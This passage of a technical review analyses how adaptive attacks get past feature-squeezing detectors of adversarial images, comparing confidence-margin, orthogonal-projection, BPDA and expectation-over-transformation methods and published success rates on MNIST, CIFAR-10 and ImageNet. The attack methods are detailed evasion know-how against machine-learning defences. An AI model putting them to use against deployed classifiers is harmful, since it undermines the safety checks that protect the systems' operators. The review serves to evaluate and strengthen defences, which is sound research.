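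The extra distortion is about 15%, and a more careful attacker could avoid most of it. For example, the image (0.51, 0.40) has a distortion of 0.369, gives class B a probability of 0.75, and also passes the detector, with a score of 0.26. Squeezing helps the attacker here, as it did with the earlier grey square that hides a 7, because it turns a change of 0.31 in the first pixel into a change of 1 in the squeezed copy.

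In this example, the network's gradient is the same for both pixels, so an optimiser that follows it always moves them by the same amount. If it starts at (0.20, 0.20), both pixels cross the cutoff together. A random restart at (0.25, 0.18) lets one cross before the other, because equal steps then take the optimiser to (0.52, 0.45).

### Raising the confidence margin

An attacker can also achieve joint success by raising κ in the ordinary Carlini/Wagner loss, without computing the detector's score or a gradient through a squeezer. At κ = 0 the misclassification is fragile, as Wiyatno and colleagues also point out, and squeezing tends to undo it. With κ = 10 the loss keeps falling until the target leads every other class by 10 logits, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

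A squeezer then has to remove most of that lead before the detector flags the image. On MNIST, the squeezed copy needs a lead of 6.5 to 8.7 to avoid detection. An attack that ends with a lead of exactly 10 can lose only 1.3 to 3.5 to the squeezing, while one with a lead of 40 can lose more than 31. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a lead of 10 can lose at least 8. These figures don't measure how much a given squeezer removes, which depends on the network and the image.

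In the two-pixel network, class B's lead is 10(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8), and the static attack stops at a lead of 1. Raising the confidence κ at first makes the attack easier to detect. With κ at 1.8, the attack ends at (0.49, 0.49), where both pixels still round to 0, and the score rises from 1.46 to 1.72. With κ at 2.2, it ends at (0.51, 0.51), where both pixels round to 1. The network then classifies the squeezed copy as B with near certainty, and the score drops to 0.20. The distortion is 0.438, more than the adaptive attack needed, because this attack moves both pixels past the cutoff when moving one would have been enough.

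*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* uses this route. It starts at κ = 10, which it gives as the setting in Xu and colleagues' own tests, and goes up to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. It also tries a variant of the attack, EAD, that adds a multiple of the L1 distance to the objective:

c · f(x′) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The L1 term favours larger changes to fewer pixels, and larger changes are more likely to move a pixel past a rounding cutoff. For the basic iterative method, which has no κ, the paper raises the perturbation budget ε instead. All of these increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label but distort the images more.

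The effect of a given κ depends on the network, because training determines the scale of the logits. When Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on softened labels, the logits were around 80 times larger than before, so a κ of 10 would be negligible. An attacker has to raise κ until the images evade the detector or no longer resemble the originals.

### When the two aims conflict

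In attacks that do include the detector's score, the score's gradient can also work against the misclassification. The two-pixel network is a simple example. At the static solution, (0.45, 0.45), the detector flags the image because P(B) is 0.73 on the image and almost 0 on the rounded copy. The rounded copy contributes no gradient, so the score's gradient comes entirely from the unrounded image. Following that gradient closes the gap by lowering P(B) on the image, which means darkening both pixels, but the misclassification requires brightening them.

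If λ is large, the optimiser returns to an image that passes the detector but that the network classifies correctly. If λ is small, it stays at a misclassified image that the detector rejects. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack does more than it needs to meet one condition and still fails the other. They add that a λ suited to the start of the search may be wrong at the end, and that in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

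In their remedy, Bryniarski and colleagues first replace the distance term with a fixed perturbation budget, as in projected gradient descent. This leaves two losses, one for the classifier and one for the detector, which they never add together.

In the selective version, each step follows only one loss. Until the network predicts the target class, the attack follows the gradient of the classification loss. It then follows the gradient of the detector's loss, and switches back if the network stops predicting the target class. There is no λ to tune, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is much larger than the other. But when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the last one, and the image moves back and forth across the class boundary.

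The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would do this damage. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss and b the gradient of the detector's loss. When it is the classifier's turn, the attack steps against

a − (a·b / b·b) b,

which is a with its component along b taken out. When it is the detector's turn, a and b change places. (As printed, the formula in the paper appears to have the two gradients in the projection the wrong way round, but the text makes clear that each step should be orthogonal to the other loss's gradient.)

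If the classification loss has gradient a = (3, 1) and the detector's loss has gradient b = (−2, 2), then a·b = −4, so the aims conflict. A small step of size α against a lowers the classification loss by about 10α but raises the detector's loss by 4α. The corrected direction is (3, 1) + ½(−2, 2) = (2, 2). A step against it lowers the classification loss by 8α, a fifth less, and leaves the detector's loss unchanged, at least for small steps, since both gradients change as the image changes.

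The projection works only if the two gradients don't lie along the same line. In the two-pixel network both lie along the same diagonal, so removing the shared component leaves no gradient to follow. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so two gradients will rarely be exactly opposed. The projection also doesn't supply a missing gradient, so the attacker still needs BPDA or something like it for rounding. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors, none of which was feature squeezing, and had to build their own differentiable stand-in for one of them.

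Neither version was better in every test, but the selective one did clearly better against one detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) later used the orthogonal step to attack detectors trained to withstand adversarial examples. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying it blindly, because avoiding wasted perturbation solves only one of the problems a detector can pose, and an attack still has to fit the defence it tests.

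## How far do detection rates fall, and why do the published figures differ?

Attacks designed to get past feature squeezing have succeeded on every image in some experiments and on almost none in others, even though the detectors were similar. The researchers set different detection thresholds and different limits on how far the attacker could change the image, and some attacks searched much better than others.

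In May 2017, Xu and colleagues wrote that adapting an attack to their detector "appears to be non-trivial" and left the question to later research. Warren He and colleagues published such an attack the following month.

### The attack of 2017

He and colleagues took 100 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarded those that the network misclassified, and ran an untargeted attack on the rest with no perturbation budget. The attack achieved joint success on every image. The detector's effect therefore shows only in the average L2 distance from the originals:

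| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

In the rows for a single squeezer, the attacker only had to make the network misclassify the squeezed image, with no score to keep low. The median filter gave almost no protection, and a larger one even helped the attacker. With a 5×5 window on MNIST, the average distance fell to 0.61, less than half the distance needed to fool the undefended network, presumably because so much smoothing damages the digits.

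Turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white produces an L2 distance of 4.76. Without a defence, a change equivalent to two pixels was enough. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.601 corresponds to changing each of the 3,072 colour values by about 3/255, a change that is hard to see.

The MNIST detector had a threshold of 0.3076. The CIFAR-10 detector lacked the non-local means filter that Xu and colleagues later added. It also had no published threshold, so He and colleagues compared average scores instead. The adversarial images averaged 0.168 and the legitimate originals averaged 0.225, so a threshold high enough to accept a typical legitimate image would also have accepted a typical adversarial one.

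### Why these distortions are only upper limits

The CIFAR-10 column contains something odd. Beating the whole detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone, although the detector includes the rounding.

An image with a low score receives nearly the same prediction before and after rounding. If the network misclassifies the image, it will almost always misclassify the rounded copy too, unless two labels are so nearly tied that a small shift changes the result. Nearly every image that beats the detector therefore beats rounding alone, so the least distortion needed to beat rounding alone can't average much more than 0.601. The attack on rounding found images with 57% more distortion than that on average, so it must have missed less distorted ones.

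Neither attack had a gradient through the rounding step, but the attack on the full detector also followed the gradient from the median-filtered copy. This probably led to broader changes and more confident misclassifications, both of which survive rounding better.

The MNIST results show the same pattern. He et al. also attacked the rounding with the Gumbel-softmax search described earlier. At one bit, the search produced an average distance of 7.49, compared with 3.86 for their main attack. At seven bits, where rounding itself moves an image by only 0.03, the averages were 5.63 and 1.33. Using only the Gumbel-softmax search at seven bits would therefore have overstated the network's resistance by a factor of about four.

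A successful attack at a distortion of 0.601 proves that 0.601 is enough, but a better attack might need less. The paper's argument that the combined detector is barely stronger than rounding alone rests on an increase of only 23% in the MNIST distortion. Both distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The finding that an informed attacker can beat the detector doesn't depend on this comparison.

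### The defenders' rerun

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their own MNIST network and their newer joint detector, starting from the same 100 digits as in their static tests. The only setting they changed was the threshold, which they lowered from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The untargeted attack achieved joint success on 68% of the digits instead of all of them. Two targeted versions succeeded on 44% (next class) and 24% (least likely class).

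Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the different network and the much smaller threshold. The successful MNIST images of 2017 had an average score of 0.209, which is 72 times the new threshold. The older detector also compared the two squeezed copies with each other, but that can at most have doubled the score, so without it the average would still be at least 36 times the new threshold. They changed the network and the threshold together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

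The successful images in the rerun had average L2 distances of 2.80, 4.14 and 4.67. The untargeted figure is far below the 4.76 of 2017, even though the rerun used a stricter threshold. The networks differ, and the rerun's average leaves out the 32 digits on which the attack failed, which were probably the hardest.

### More confident attacks on the same detector

An attack can fail even when a successful adversarial image exists. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen used the same networks, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and attacked 100 random test images from each dataset. None of their attacks included a term for the detector in its objective. They strengthened CW and EAD by raising the confidence margin κ, and the basic iterative method by raising its L∞ limit. The table compares some of their MNIST results with the rerun.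 Each cell gives the success rate, then the average L2 distance.

| | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack, rerun by Xu and colleagues | 68% (2.80) | 44% (4.14) | 24% (4.67) |
| CW, κ = 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (2.75) | 0% (3.21) |
| CW, κ = 20 | 15% (2.47) | 10% (3.42) | 24% (3.98) |
| CW, κ = 30 | 64% (3.02) | 67% (3.97) | 91% (4.81) |
| CW, κ = 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
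| EAD, κ = 20 | 80% (2.77) | 65% (3.75) | 78% (4.12) |
| EAD, κ = 40 | 97% (3.80) | 100% (5.11) | 100% (5.53) |

At κ = 20, EAD (the variant that also penalises the L1 distance) succeeded more often than the adaptive attack in all three columns, with slightly less distortion in each. The two studies used different digits and averaged distortion over different sets of images, but the gap between 24% and 78% is far too large for those differences to explain. Most of the attack's failures in the rerun probably occurred because it was poorly suited to the new threshold.

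The likely reason is the margin by which the wrong class must lead. As calculated earlier, a squeezed MNIST digit must give the wrong class a lead of 6.5 to 8.7 logits to pass the threshold of 0.0029, but only 1.7 to 3.9 to pass 0.3076. Xu and colleagues changed the threshold but left the rest of the attack the same. If a larger lead no longer reduced the loss once the wrong class was narrowly ahead, the optimiser would have done little to widen it. The CW results fit this explanation. At κ = 10, the detector rejects an image if squeezing removes only a few logits of the lead, and no images evaded it.

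At κ = 30 and above, the CW attack passed the detector most often when it targeted the least likely class, even though that class should be the hardest to reach. A targeted attack has to put its class κ above all the others, while an untargeted attack only has to put some wrong class κ above the right one, so a second wrong class can be close behind the first. If squeezing then shifts even 0.15% of the probability from one wrong class to the other, the detector rejects the image.

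### What the clipping test measures

Xu and colleagues argue that none of these success rates is a useful measure of robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. Without a limit, an attacker can always cause a misclassification, if necessary by replacing the image with a different one. They therefore clipped the adaptive attack's change to each pixel at a chosen ε and counted how many images still worked. At ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate was 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted ones.

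However, the attack had minimised the L2 distance instead of searching for images within that limit, so it changed some pixels by a large amount. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 in the untargeted images and almost 0.9 in the targeted ones. If every changed pixel in an untargeted image had changed by 0.79, an L2 distance of 2.80 would come from about 13 pixels, and clipping those changes to 0.3 would reduce the distance to about 1.1. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.3 can change all 784 pixels by that amount, for an L2 distance of up to 8.4.

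A small example shows how clipping can miss a solution. Suppose that changes of a and b to two pixels fool a network whenever

2a + b ≥ 1.

The attack succeeds if 2a + b reaches 1, and the solution with the smallest L2 distance is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Clipping these to a limit of 0.35 per pixel gives 0.35 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails. But 0.35 and 0.35 are also within the limit, and they give 1.05. An attack that searched within the limit from the start would have changed the second pixel more to make up for the first.

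The defenders' static results suggest that something similar happened here. BIM, which unlike the clipped attack searches within an L∞ limit, was run against the same detector at 0.3 without using any information about it. The detector caught 97.9% of BIM's successful examples, which is consistent with missing one in 47, so BIM fooled both the classifier and the detector on about 2% of attempts. The clipped adaptive attack did so on 1%. Each figure rests on about one image, so the difference is not meaningful, but an attack designed to evade the detector should do clearly better than one that isn't. The clipped rates are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve at 0.3. A fairer test would run projected gradient descent within the limit, with BPDA for the rounding step and a loss for every squeezed copy.

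### Why rounding protects digits at 0.3

Even a much better attack would be limited on MNIST, because a change of 0.3 can't move a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the 1-bit cutoff. The attacker can alter the rounded copy only by changing grey pixels (those between 0.2 and 0.8), which lie mainly along the edges of the strokes.

He et al. calculated that rounding their digits to one bit moves them by an average L2 distance of 2.57. Rounding moves each grey pixel by at least 0.2, so a digit at that distance can contain at most 165 grey pixels (2.57² divided by 0.2²), and probably has far fewer. The attacker has to make the network practically certain of a wrong class on the rounded copy by flipping some of these pixels.

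An attack limited to perturbations of 0.3 may be able to keep some digits misclassified after 1-bit rounding. On BIM images made at 0.3, rounding raised the network's accuracy from 9% to 87%. The other 13% were still misclassified, even though BIM does not account for rounding. How often an attack designed to survive rounding would succeed at 0.3 is an open question, but rounding clearly removes most of the attacker's options.

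The protection from rounding depends on both the attacker's limit and the dataset. An attacker who can change each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can push every pixel across the cutoff and turn the rounded copy into any black-and-white picture. On CIFAR-10, the detector rounds to five bits, so neighbouring levels are only about 8/255 apart and no colour value is much more than 4/255 from a cutoff. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 can therefore push any colour value across a cutoff.

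### Colour images at the usual budgets

Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 defences with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, or with an L2 budget of 0.5. Sharma and Chen set no budget for the CW attack, but they report how the distortion grew as they raised κ:

| κ | Untargeted success | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 0.033 | 0% | 0% |
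| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 0.073 | 51% | 6% |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 0.130 | 98% | 94% |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 0.243 | 100% | 100% |

According to Sharma and Chen, the defenders themselves used κ = 10, the setting in the first row. At that setting, one in three untargeted adversarial images evaded the detector. The 2018 test couldn't have shown this because all of its CW attacks were targeted, and targeted attacks also fail at this setting.

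The detector's performance under a fixed budget is harder to judge. At κ = 10, the average distortion is within the L2 budget and just over the L∞ budget. From κ = 30 upwards, it exceeds both. But we can't tell from an average how many individual images were within the budget, or whether those were the ones that passed the detector. Sharma and Chen say that they averaged over "successful examples", yet they give distortions for attacks with a success rate of 0%. The averages must therefore cover every image that fooled the network, including those that the detector rejected.

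The L∞ figures are also a poor guide to what an L∞ attack would need, because the CW attack here minimised L2 distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which is more than the average of 1.416 at κ = 50, where 96% of the untargeted images got past the detector. An attack that spread the same amount of change more evenly could therefore stay within 8/255, but the perturbation would be different and might not work as well.

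Sharma and Chen's only L∞ attack was the basic iterative method, which they call I-FGSM. They ran it at a series of budgets and reported the lowest one at which it reached its highest success rate. The untargeted version reached 100% at 0.07, about 18/255. Its success rate at the next lower budget they tested, 0.04 (about 10/255), must have been below 100%, but they don't give the figure. The targeted versions reached 100% only at 0.3.

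The defenders' static tests give lower bounds for these numbers. FGSM, with changes of about 4/255, both fooled the CIFAR-10 network and passed the detector on roughly 67% of attempts. An untargeted attacker with a budget of 8/255 can do at least that well, because the budget also allows smaller changes. For the L2 budget of 0.5, BIM succeeded on about 41% of attempts with changes of at most 0.008 per value. Even if every value changed by that amount, the L2 distance would be 0.44, so all of these images are within the budget.

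Results from another dataset are similar. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that reran several detectors, tested feature squeezing on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The detector caught 47.5% of FGSM images with perturbations of 8/255 and 51.9% with perturbations of 16/255, with 5.1% false positives. These attacks, too, were not designed to evade the detector.

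The CIFAR-10 figures do not show how far above 67% an adaptive attack would get at 8/255, or whether targeted attacks would work there.

### Later adaptive tests

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) attacked individual squeezers on ImageNet with an iterative L∞ attack, which was also designed to keep the heat map used to explain the network's prediction looking normal. For the smoothing filters, the researchers added the cross-entropy between the predictions on the original and squeezed images to the loss. For rounding, they first attacked the rounded image, taking steps large enough to move between rounding levels, and then searched near the original photograph for an image with the same predictions.

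Each squeezer was tested against two versions of the attack, aimed at different heat-map methods. Before the adaptation, a 3×3 median filter detected about 99% of both, and afterwards it detected 16.5% and 3.4%. For 2-bit rounding, the rates fell from 84.1% and 94.0% to 11.7% and 29.4%. Rates fell least for non-local means, from about 75% to 51.7% and 29.4%. The attack only had to evade one squeezer at a time, so these rates don't apply to the joint detector.

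*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) attacked the joint detectors, including the non-local means filter that had kept Xu and colleagues from running an adaptive attack on colour images. It used an L2 attack with random target classes and the simplest form of BPDA. The attack reached the target class and evaded the detector on 98.1% of MNIST images, 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 85.1% of ImageNet images. These rates are much higher than the defenders' 44% and 24% for targeted attacks on MNIST. Having a usable gradient through the rounding probably explains part of the difference.

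The attack had no fixed budget, and the average L2 distances were large. They were 5.67 on MNIST, equivalent to turning 32 pixels from black to white, and 1.24 on CIFAR-10, or about 6/255 per colour value. The experiment's description includes the squeezers used but no threshold or false-positive rate.

The same study also tested the attack on images that belong to none of the network's classes. The attack made the MNIST network and its detector accept CIFAR-10 photographs as a chosen digit 99.2% of the time. The average distance was only 2.12, less than half of what the attack needed when starting from another digit. But when it started from MNIST digits, it beat the ImageNet detector only 3.1% of the time. These images aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, since they have no correct class, but they matter if an attacker only needs the system to accept something.

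Two papers from 2026 test newer detectors at a false-positive rate of about 5%. One of them, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), attacks a detector that uses a second network to check the first one's predictions. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 57% of the successful targeted examples got past the detector. The paper also attacks several older detectors directly, but not feature squeezing.

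*TriScore* (2026) is closer to feature squeezing, since part of its score measures whether predictions stay the same when the image is transformed. It shows how much a result can depend on λ, the weight that the attacker gives to the detector. The table gives the joint success rate for four networks:

| λ | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (detector ignored) | 77.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% | 16.3% |
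| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 87.4% | 80.6% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 21.6% |

At λ = 4, the attack used full knowledge of the detector but did worse on three of the four networks than an attack that ignored the detector. If the researchers had tried only that value, they could have reported that the detector stops at least three quarters of adaptive attacks. The defenders' rerun on MNIST could also overstate how well the detector works, because it used settings that He and colleagues had chosen for another network and a much looser threshold.

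### The results side by side

These studies don't all measure the same thing. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports the share of attack attempts that fail, either because the network classifies the image correctly or because the detector rejects it (one minus the joint success rate).

The share of failed attempts can differ from the detection rate, because some failed attempts may never have fooled the network. In the defenders' untargeted rerun, 32% of attempts failed, but the detection rate was not necessarily 32%. The two figures match only when every attempt fools the network, as in the 2017 attack, where 100% joint success means a detection rate of 0%.

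Vashagh and Razavi-Far's bypass rate covers only images that had already fooled the network, so it doesn't measure how often an attack both fools the network and evades the detector. It also doesn't add up to 100% with their detection rate (57.2% and 38.8% on CIFAR-10), presumably because they calculated the two with different thresholds.

The table below covers the tests of feature squeezing. Where it gives three values, they are for the untargeted, next-class and least-likely-class attacks, in that order.

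| Study and data | Threshold | What the attack used | Limit on change | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3076, older score | Network and detector | None; mean L2 4.76 | 100% untargeted |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two squeezers | None set; mean score 0.168 | Network and detector | None; mean L2 0.601 | 100% untargeted |
| Xu and colleagues, MNIST | 0.0029 | Network and detector | None; mean L2 2.80, 4.14, 4.67 | 68%, 44%, 24% |
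| The same images, clipped | 0.0029 | Network and detector | L∞ 0.3, applied afterwards | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Sharma and Chen, MNIST, EAD at κ = 40 | 0.0029 | Network only, high confidence | None; mean L2 3.80, 5.11, 5.53 | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Sharma and Chen, CIFAR-10, CW at κ = 10 | 1.1402 | Network only | None; mean L2 0.27, 0.37, 0.45 | 32%, 0%, 0% |
| Sharma and Chen, CIFAR-10, CW at κ = 50 | 1.1402 | Network only, high confidence | None; mean L2 1.42, 1.95, 2.13 | 96%, 98%, 94% |
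| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 1.1402 | Network only | L∞ about 4/255 | About 67% untargeted (estimate) |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, BIM | 1.1402 | Network only | L∞ 0.008 | About 41% untargeted (estimate) |
| *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, ImageNet, single squeezers | Separate for each squeezer | Network and squeezer | L∞ | Not given; detection rate 3% to 52% |
| *Better the Devil you Know*, MNIST | Not given | Network and squeezers | None; mean L2 5.67 | 98.1%, random target |
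| *Better the Devil you Know*, CIFAR-10 | Not given | Network and squeezers | None; mean L2 1.24 | 100%, random target |
| *Better the Devil you Know*, ImageNet | Not given | Network and squeezers | None | 85.1%, random target |

A threshold of 0.0029 gave a false-positive rate of 3.98% on MNIST, and a threshold of 1.1402 gave 4.93% on CIFAR-10. None of these studies tests the full joint detector with an attack optimised against it, a search within a fixed budget and a stated false-positive rate.

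### The dispute over permitted distortion

The two sides, both judging by eye, also disagree about what the successful images look like. He and colleagues call an L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST very small. Xu and colleagues say that unlimited attacks often produce unrecognisable or obviously suspicious images, and they print examples from the rerun, whose average distances were no larger than 4.76. Sharma and Chen say their EAD images, at similar distances, have minimal visual distortion, but they concede that their I-FGSM images on MNIST are clearly distorted.

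Neither norm fully captures how much an image appears to change. If an attacker turns one black pixel white in the corner of an MNIST digit, the L∞ distance is 1, well over the limit of 0.3, but any reader would still see the same digit. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.3 stays within the limit but covers the picture in obvious grey noise. The L∞ limit also suits 1-bit rounding especially well, because it rules out the change from black to white that rounding can't undo.

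Xu and colleagues are right that a success rate means little without a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, since the attacker could simply submit a different digit. Sharma and Chen propose testing defences against attacks up to the greatest strength at which the images still look like the originals. That is closer to what matters, but two research groups could disagree about when an image stops looking like the original. A fixed limit is cruder but makes results comparable.

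On MNIST, whether the detector works depends on which changes to an image are allowed. If each pixel may change by at most 0.3, the published attacks on the joint detector almost always fail, although the adaptive attack's search was never restricted to that limit. If an attacker may instead change a couple of dozen pixels by any amount, the detector stops very few attacks. The choice matters much less for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where simple attacks that ignore the detector already evade it often, with distortions that both sides would accept as small.

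## Can randomness, more detectors or adversarial training restore detection?

### A random rounding cutoff

If an attacker knows that a detector rounds at 0.5, they can leave a pixel at 0.51 and be sure that it turns white. Xu and colleagues tried to remove that certainty by drawing the cutoff at random. They ran the adaptive attack from their MNIST rerun against the randomised detector, then let the attacker respond by optimising against three cutoffs at once. The table gives the joint success rates:

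| | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff, same attack | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Randomizing the cutoff stopped about three quarters of the untargeted attacks that had worked before. The attack on three cutoffs recovered more than half of the lost success rate, though it needed larger distortions. When targeting the least likely class, it succeeded more often against the random cutoff than the original attack had against the fixed one. A random cutoff should not be easier to beat than a fixed one, so the original attack's 24% success rate probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the detector.

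The two-pixel network from earlier shows where the extra distortion comes from. The image (0.51, 0.40) fooled that network and passed a detector that rounds at 0.5. Suppose the cutoff is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The image then passes only if the cutoff lies between its two pixel values, which happens in 55% of draws. If the attacker changes the image to (0.61, 0.30), the first pixel always turns white and the second always turns black, so the image passes every time. The network's prediction and the detector's score are the same as before, but the L2 distortion rises 14%, from 0.369 to 0.422.

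A defender could widen the range of cutoffs to make this harder, but the random cutoff also changes how legitimate digits are rounded. The MNIST threshold is only 0.0029, so even small changes in predictions from one cutoff to the next could cause the detector to flag legitimate digits.

Randomness should help more when the attacker has a fixed limit per pixel. With a limit of 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, the attacker can make any pixel white if it starts at 0.2 or above. If the cutoff is random and can be as high as 0.6, only pixels that start at 0.3 or above are certain to turn white. The attacker already had few usable grey pixels, and the random cutoff removes some of them. Xu and colleagues' success rates don't measure this benefit, because the attack had no per-pixel limit.

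A random detector also gives the attacker a reason to try again. If every submission of an image had an independent 17% chance of passing, an attacker who submitted it ten times would have an 84% chance of getting it through at least once. If instead the same 17% of images passed at every cutoff, resubmitting would gain nothing. Resubmitting would also produce several rejections, so it works only if the defender ignores them.

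### Averaging over the randomness

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, generalises the attack on three cutoffs. The attacker looks for an image that works on average over the defence's random choices, by minimising

E_t [ L(g(t(x′))) ],

where t is one random draw of the transformation and L is the attacker's loss. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, say 30, and applies each of them to the current image. They compute the gradient of the loss for each of the 30 results, average the gradients, and change the image slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. For the next step they draw 30 new transformations. Changes that help at one cutoff and hurt at another tend to cancel out, while changes that help at most cutoffs accumulate. Each step costs about 30 times as much computation as before. Against a detector, L must also cover the unsqueezed image, which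 has to receive the same wrong prediction.

Rounding has zero gradient whatever the cutoff, so averaging the gradient over 30 draws still gives zero, and the attacker needs BPDA or a similar stand-in for each draw. But a random cutoff makes the average loss change gradually as a pixel brightens, whereas with a fixed cutoff the loss would stay flat and then jump. For example, with cutoffs spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a pixel at 0.45 turns white in 25% of draws and a pixel at 0.50 in 50%. The attacker can estimate the slope of the average loss by comparing the loss at different cutoffs.

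Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, question whether attackers usually need EOT. They studied defences that randomly transform the input before classifying it, and found that most had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary projected gradient descent. This is plausibly because an attack with hundreds of small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it already does much of the averaging that EOT would do.

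They also describe a trade-off. A random transformation protects a model only if the model responds differently to different draws, but those differences also cause errors on legitimate images. Defenders therefore often train the model to ignore the transformation, which weakens the protection. This analysis covers classification rather than detection, but feature squeezing has a similar constraint, because its false-positive rate stays low only if the squeezers barely change predictions on legitimate images.

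### Secret rounding to prime numbers

*Provable Adversarial Detection* proposes a detector that also rounds unpredictably, but it uses a fixed secret instead of fresh random draws. It multiplies each pixel value by 10^k, drops the fraction, and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether it moves down or up. With k = 2, a pixel at 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the pixel ends up as 0.37 or 0.41.

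The detector then finds the image's nearest neighbours among legitimate reference images twice, once by the network's internal features and once by the prime-rounded pixels. An adversarial change should move the features towards the wrong class while barely changing the pixels, so the two sets of neighbours should no longer match. To compare the sets, the detector uses the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance, which pairs up their points and measures how much the distances within one set differ from those within the other. It also compares the neighbours' class labels, repeats the comparison with the centres of large clusters, and passes six resulting numbers to a trained classifier.

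The paper claims the first guarantees of when detection must succeed. Its main theorem concerns the GW distance for an adversarial image. In feature space, the proof splits the image's neighbours into a near group and a far group, with a share θ of them in the far group and a gap γ between the two groups' distances from the image. If D is the largest distance between any two neighbours in prime-rounded space, then with high probability

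GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)² when γ > D,

and otherwise the bound is zero. The guarantee therefore has force only if the gap in one space is larger than the whole neighbourhood in the other. The paper gives an example with γ = 3.567. If that example comes from CIFAR-10, its default dataset, the condition requires neighbouring images to differ by less than about 16/255 per colour value. Different photographs usually differ by much more, so the bound is probably zero there.

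A useful guarantee also needs the adversarial distance to be larger than the legitimate one. The paper's theorem about that margin defines it as the largest of two differences and zero, which makes the theorem true even when there is no margin. The paper further claims that the margin grows with the square of the perturbation. That claim depends on an assumption about how far a perturbation of size ε moves the d-dimensional input's features:

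E[(feature movement)²] ≤ dσ²ε²,

where σ is a constant. This caps the movement, but growth would require a minimum. In the paper's own explicit version of the lower bound, the possible movement is subtracted, so the guarantee weakens as ε rises. Other steps assume that the perturbation doesn't change which reference images are nearest, although the detector is based on adversarial images moving towards a different class. The paper itself limits the guarantees to local geometry and says that they depend on these assumptions. They also apply to a threshold on the GW distance, not to the trained classifier that makes the final decision.

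The role of the primes is doubtful too. With k = 4, adjacent shades of an 8-bit image are 39 or 40 integers apart, while the largest gap between primes in that range is 36. The rounding therefore preserves every change of shade and moves no pixel by as much as one shade. The same is true of larger k, and reported accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7% as k went from 3 to 8. This suggests that the detector mostly compares the network's features with nearly unaltered pixels. But the paper also reports that ordinary uniform rounding gave 62% accuracy in the same detector, against 94% for primes. That difference is hard to explain unless the uniform rounding was much coarser.

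The researchers did run an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the network and the method but not the secret bits. The attack maximises

ℓ(f(x), y) − λ E_b [ C(x, x₀; b) ],

where ℓ is the classification loss and C measures how far the image's features have moved from those of the original, x₀. The expectation over b averages the penalty over guesses at the secret bits, as EOT does. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three small-image datasets, compared with about 97% for most static attacks on CIFAR-10.

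This is a much weaker test than an attack on the detector's score. The penalty C discourages moving the network's features at all, but the image can't be misclassified unless they move. An attacker who targeted the score could let the features move as long as the two neighbourhoods still matched. The description of the attack also omits the perturbation budget and the number of steps. Withholding the bits probably mattered less. At k = 4, a wrong guess changes a pixel by less than one shade, so an attacker who guessed every bit wrong would still have almost the right image.

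### Adding more detectors

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, combining them leaves only 0.1% of attacks missed by all three. But independence is a reasonable hope only for attacks that ignore the detectors, because an adaptive attacker searches for images that all three miss.

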